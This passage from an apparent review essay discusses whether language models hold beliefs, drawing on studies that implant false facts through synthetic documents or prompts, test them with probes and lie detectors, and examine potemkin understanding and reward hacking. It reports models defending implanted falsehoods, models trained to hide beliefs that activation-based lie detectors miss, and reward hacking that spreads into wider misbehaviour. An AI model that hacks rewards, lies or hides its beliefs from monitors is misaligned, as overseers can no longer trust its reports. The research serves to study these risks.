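| **Practical tasks, such as writing code** | Usually used the fact, unless it was egregious | Mostly failed | Usually used the fact, unless it was egregious |
| **Indirect questions and estimates** | Often used the fact | Mostly failed | Often used the fact |
| **Criticism and debate** | Often gave the fact up | Mostly failed | Usually kept it, except for some egregious facts |

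### Using the fact where nobody mentions it

The tests of practical use gave the model tasks where the false fact was relevant, without asking about it. For example, a model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. Other questions concerned a consequence of the fact, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The questions least directly related to the fact required a rough estimate. To estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, for instance, the model had to consider how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

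Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each response by whether it fitted the false fact or the true one better. Slocum and colleagues excluded the responses it classified as ambiguous. On the propensity view, those responses matter, because a model that did not use a relevant fact might well respond ambiguously, and that should count against its believing the fact.

Models that had learned false facts from documents sometimes used them in contexts very different from those documents. One that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the models sided with the false fact just as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

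The variety of the documents mattered. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description did about as well as one trained on varied documents when asked directly about baking temperatures, but much worse on the indirect tests.

However, variety might help either by leading the model to connect the new fact with what it already knows, as Slocum and colleagues think, or by putting more of the fact's consequences into the training text. Their background stories included implications of each fact, so a model might have been trained on text about hot ovens wearing out before it was asked about maintenance. A stricter test would remove from the documents every consequence needed to answer the questions.

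These models also brought up the facts they had learned when those facts weren't relevant. In one example, a model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When someone asked it what to consider in choosing a career in health policy, it mentioned the drug. On the propensity view, such a response isn't evidence of belief, because the drug wasn't relevant to the question. Adding web pages to the training and putting a special marker at the start of each synthetic document greatly reduced these irrelevant mentions but didn't eliminate them.

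*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites evidence that training on synthetic documents can also damage models' abilities and make their preferences less coherent. An experimenter should therefore check that a model which uses a false fact everywhere hasn't become more credulous in general.

### What happens under challenge?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models would defend the false facts. They told the models that someone had just trained them on something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against them for four turns.

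Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world. The main exceptions were egregiously false claims. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They encouraged it to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and to look for contradictions. It changed sides during its reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases. In one example, it wrote that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still chose 450°F.

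Sticking to a claim when challenged is not obviously a sign of belief. A person who gives up an opinion after hearing a good argument still believed it before, and Shanahan required that believers be able to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. The challenges are more useful for distinguishing a model that believes something from one that is pretending to. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning.

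They also put a warning at the top of every training document, saying that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened the models' acceptance of egregious facts but made little or no difference to more plausible ones, even though the models could easily recognise from it that the documents were false. Removing every sign of a credible source from the documents also had little effect.

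An observer who takes the intentional stance would expect a rational agent not to believe a document labelled as false. Once training is over, she can predict the model well by ascribing the false belief to it, but she could not have used Dennett's rules for working out what an agent *ought* to believe to predict that it would acquire this belief. To predict that, she has to take the design stance, because she needs to know how training works.

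### Facts in the prompt and facts learned in training

A fact given in the prompt works differently from one learned in training, even within a single conversation. A model prompted with a false fact can apply it in many tasks but often drops it when challenged, perhaps because its training still makes the true answer more likely.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the flexibility of a prompt with the strength of training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that were each written as if one of thousands of false facts were true, and put that fact in a labelled slot before the document. They then put a new false fact in the slot and used the model as a normal chatbot.

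One of their false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked the model for the city's height above sea level and for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that took the altitude into account. They also asked for the best ferry routes for seeing the New York skyline, and mentioned in the question that the city is on the Atlantic coast. A model that had accepted the false fact would have to reject that premise.

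On simple questions about new facts, the original model's "belief rate" was 9 per cent. It rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 other facts and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000. But when users pushed back twice, the trained model kept asserting a new fact less often than models that had learned that fact from documents about it.

Their belief rate is stricter than the propensity view requires, because a response counts as a failure if the model mentions the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. A person who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" and then leaves home in time to catch it is still using the information. In a smaller experiment, the original model followed the false fact in 30 per cent of its responses, which is a better measure of use than the 8 per cent in which it did so without citing the prompt.

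Citing the prompt can still suggest that a model doesn't fully endorse a claim, so Sutradhar and Roger tried rewarding the model for not citing it. They warn that this may only teach a model not to mention its source, without changing how much it believes the information.

They found similar trends with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and used no model with more than 27 billion parameters. Stronger models might more easily detect conflicts between a fact in the prompt and what they learned in training. But when Slocum and colleagues implanted facts in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the method worked at least as well on the larger ones as on the smaller ones. In the GPT-4.1 family, it worked best on the largest model. The strongest models of 2026 are more capable than GPT-4.1, so the experiments are worth repeating on them.

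### One fact in five contexts

The false baking temperature can show how to interpret the same evidence under the propensity view and the intentional stance. The table gives simplified results for three imaginary models, based on the general pattern Slocum and colleagues found. "Yes" means the model's response is based on 450°F.

| Context | Edited model | Prompted model | Document-trained model |
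|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks how hot the oven should be | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It writes the program for a smart oven | No | Yes | Yes |
| It lists safety rules for a bakery | No | Yes | Yes |
| It estimates a bakery's maintenance costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone tells it to ignore what it was told and answer from first principles | No | No | Yes |
| **Propensity view: share of contexts** | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
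| **Intentional stance: best interpretation** | It believes 350°F and has one stock answer | It believes 350°F and is going along with the prompt | It believes 450°F |

On both accounts, the edited model lacks a full-fledged belief in 450°F, and the document-trained model is the best candidate for having one. The accounts differ about the prompted model. Diamond sets no passing score, but the prompted model's four contexts out of five is close to the document-trained model's score.

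An observer who takes the intentional stance would compare two interpretations of the prompted model. Either it believes that cakes bake at 450°F, or it believes they bake at 350°F and wants to do as the prompt says. Suppose that each interpretation predicts the model's response correctly nine times out of ten. In the first four contexts, both predict that the model will use 450°F, so those results don't change the odds. When challenged, a model that believed the claim would usually stick to 450°F, while one that was only following the prompt would usually drop it. The prompted model drops it, which multiplies the odds that it was only following the prompt by nine.

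Suppose the experimenter adds five more tasks without a challenge, such as writing a recipe or choosing an oven glove, and the prompted model uses 450°F in all of them. Its score on the propensity view rises to nine out of ten. On the intentional stance, the odds stay at nine to one against belief, because both interpretations also predicted the new results.

Diamond could answer that the prompted model is using different information, namely that the prompt gives the temperature as 450°F. That information is relevant to the model's goal of following the prompt, and it stops being relevant when someone tells the model to ignore what it was told. This reply is sensible, but it means we can't score a model on the propensity view until we know the model's goals. The experimenter therefore has to vary the model's apparent goals as well as its tasks.

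The model that accepted the inverse cube law is harder to classify. It used the law in physics problems, although no prompt had told it to pretend the law was true, but rejected the law when criticising a text. Like Ben with his closed bridge, it may be somewhere between believing and not believing. We can predict its behaviour better by saying that it uses the law when it calculates but not when it criticises than by saying simply that it does or doesn't believe the law.

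A real experiment would need many responses in each context, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. It would also need the same tests on the unmodified model. Llama's answers already agreed with many of the false claims about events after its training data ended, before any were implanted, because the false versions were more plausible than what actually happened.

### Can a probe read a model's beliefs?

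Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the network. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that tries to work out something about the sentence from these numbers alone. A common kind uses this formula:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

Here *h* is a list of activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list *w*, adds up the results, and adds a constant *b*. A total above zero gives a probability above one half, so the probe classifies the sentence as true. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples they have already labelled true or false.

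Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why someone might prefer examining a model's internals to watching what it does. Researchers can pay people to reveal their beliefs. Suppose a woman states a probability *x* for some claim, and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*<sup>2</sup> dollars if it is false. If she thinks the claim is 70 per cent likely, she can expect 79 cents for saying so but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can read every number inside it, change some of them, and rerun it from the same state.

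They also answer Shanahan's argument that a bare model only predicts words. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people also came to keep track of many truths. Training a network to predict text could have a similar side effect.

But a probe can be right about many sentences without detecting belief. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann examined a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that had done well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing, so it had detected something other than truth. Researchers can easily add negations to the training examples, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For instance, nearly every settled fact they could use is also widely believed and easy to check online.

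Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for an inner state to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It should mostly mark true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
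- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work on different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when deciding what to write.

The last requirement is the closest to the propensity view, because an inner mark that didn't affect the model's output would not be a readiness to do anything. Uniformity concerns many facts on different subjects, whereas Diamond asked how many tasks one fact can serve. A model might mark truths uniformly and still fail to use a particular one when planning. On Dennett's account, belief doesn't depend on any of the four requirements, but a state that met them all could help explain why the intentional stance works.

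Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on general knowledge and then tested it on the implanted facts. It usually classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false, except when the false fact was egregious. This happened with both prompted and document-trained models, although prompted models often give up the false fact when someone challenges them. The prompt may have temporarily changed what the model believed, as Smith and colleagues suspected when Gemini insisted that it was Qwen. Or the probe may detect what a conversation treats as true, whether or not the model believes it.

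In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer in the role of people whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing lie-detection probes on the 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers that a model had given in the same role.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and had it classify the remaining one. They call these probes adversarial because the training examples include implanted facts. The probes identified most of the falsehoods. The model had learned all the ones they missed from documents.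 Of the falsehoods learned this way, the probes missed every one about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

A detectable difference doesn't mean that the model disbelieves a fact. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probes may have picked up traces of how the documents were written. Similarly, someone might be able to tell which of our beliefs came from tabloids, but that wouldn't show that we doubt them.

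Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make it more likely to produce. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These came up often when the original model processed a false fact from the slot, but the trained model processed such facts much as it did true ones. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't just pretending, though a model could presumably reject a claim without its activations favouring any of the words on their list.

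Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on lies that prompts led 31 open-weight models to tell. The models had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and all four detectors did better on the more capable ones. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On these models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. The test's design accounts for part of that success, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to establish what the models believed.

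### Models that define a concept and can't apply it

A language model's correct statement is weaker evidence of what it will do than a person's would be. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example from GPT-4o in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. When asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, the model correctly said that alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

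Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few questions are enough to find it. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid, and call the correct one *f*\*. A "keystone" is a smallest set of examples such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them is *f*\*, so a person who gets them all right understands the concept. If a language model can misunderstand in ways that no human does, it can pass the exam without understanding the concept. They call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built.

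"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed to produce a suitable example 40 per cent of the time, and failed just as often to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

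The published failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55 on a scale where 1 is no better than a coin toss, so the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better overall than some of the others. All seven models are now well behind the leading ones, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Diamond would take these results as evidence that the models' information about the concepts is narrow. But he also thought that using information takes skill. A person may know which lines of a sonnet rhyme and be unable to write one. GPT-4o used the rule to explain the rhyme scheme and to check its own line, but not to compose the line, so it may have lacked skill. Some humans would probably make such mistakes too. The researchers tested the models on psychological biases using posts from a Reddit forum where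 people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with those scientists about some of the posts.

### Stated values and actual choices

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked commercial and open models to state their values, reason about a situation, and then write what they would say in it. Across 4,941 scenarios, the dialogue often didn't match the stated values, even when the models had reasoned explicitly first. Daniel's conduct in the diner doesn't match his stated views either, but all the evidence about the models is text. A model that writes a curt reply in an imagined conversation may be predicting what people tend to say there.

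*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a simpler check. A model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, then faced the same choice with the values behind each action spelled out. Models usually made the same choice more often if developers had trained them further to behave well, though the smallest Llama 3 model was an exception. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, larger models also usually made the same choice more often than smaller ones. A changed choice isn't necessarily a failure, since spelling out the values might remind the model of something it had overlooked, as seeing the bridge does for Ben.

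*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports the most surprising mismatch. The study concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work during training. Earlier research had found that a model that learns to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, but not if the developers' prompts present the hacking as acceptable while the model is learning it. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by adding documents that described reward hacking as acceptable to an earlier stage of training.

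The documents led the models to describe reward hacking favourably and to approve more of their own attempts at it. But when the models later learned to hack, they began to misbehave widely, as if they had learned to do something wrong. The same method could steer what models learned from later training when it gave them a new association, but it was unreliable when it had to replace an existing one, such as the link between hacking and bad behaviour.

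The propensity view may not count this as a failure to use a belief, because Diamond's definition concerns what someone does in pursuit of a goal, and a model doesn't choose how training will change it. But if an observer had heard these models approve of reward hacking and relied on that to predict how they would behave after learning to do it, the prediction would have been badly wrong.
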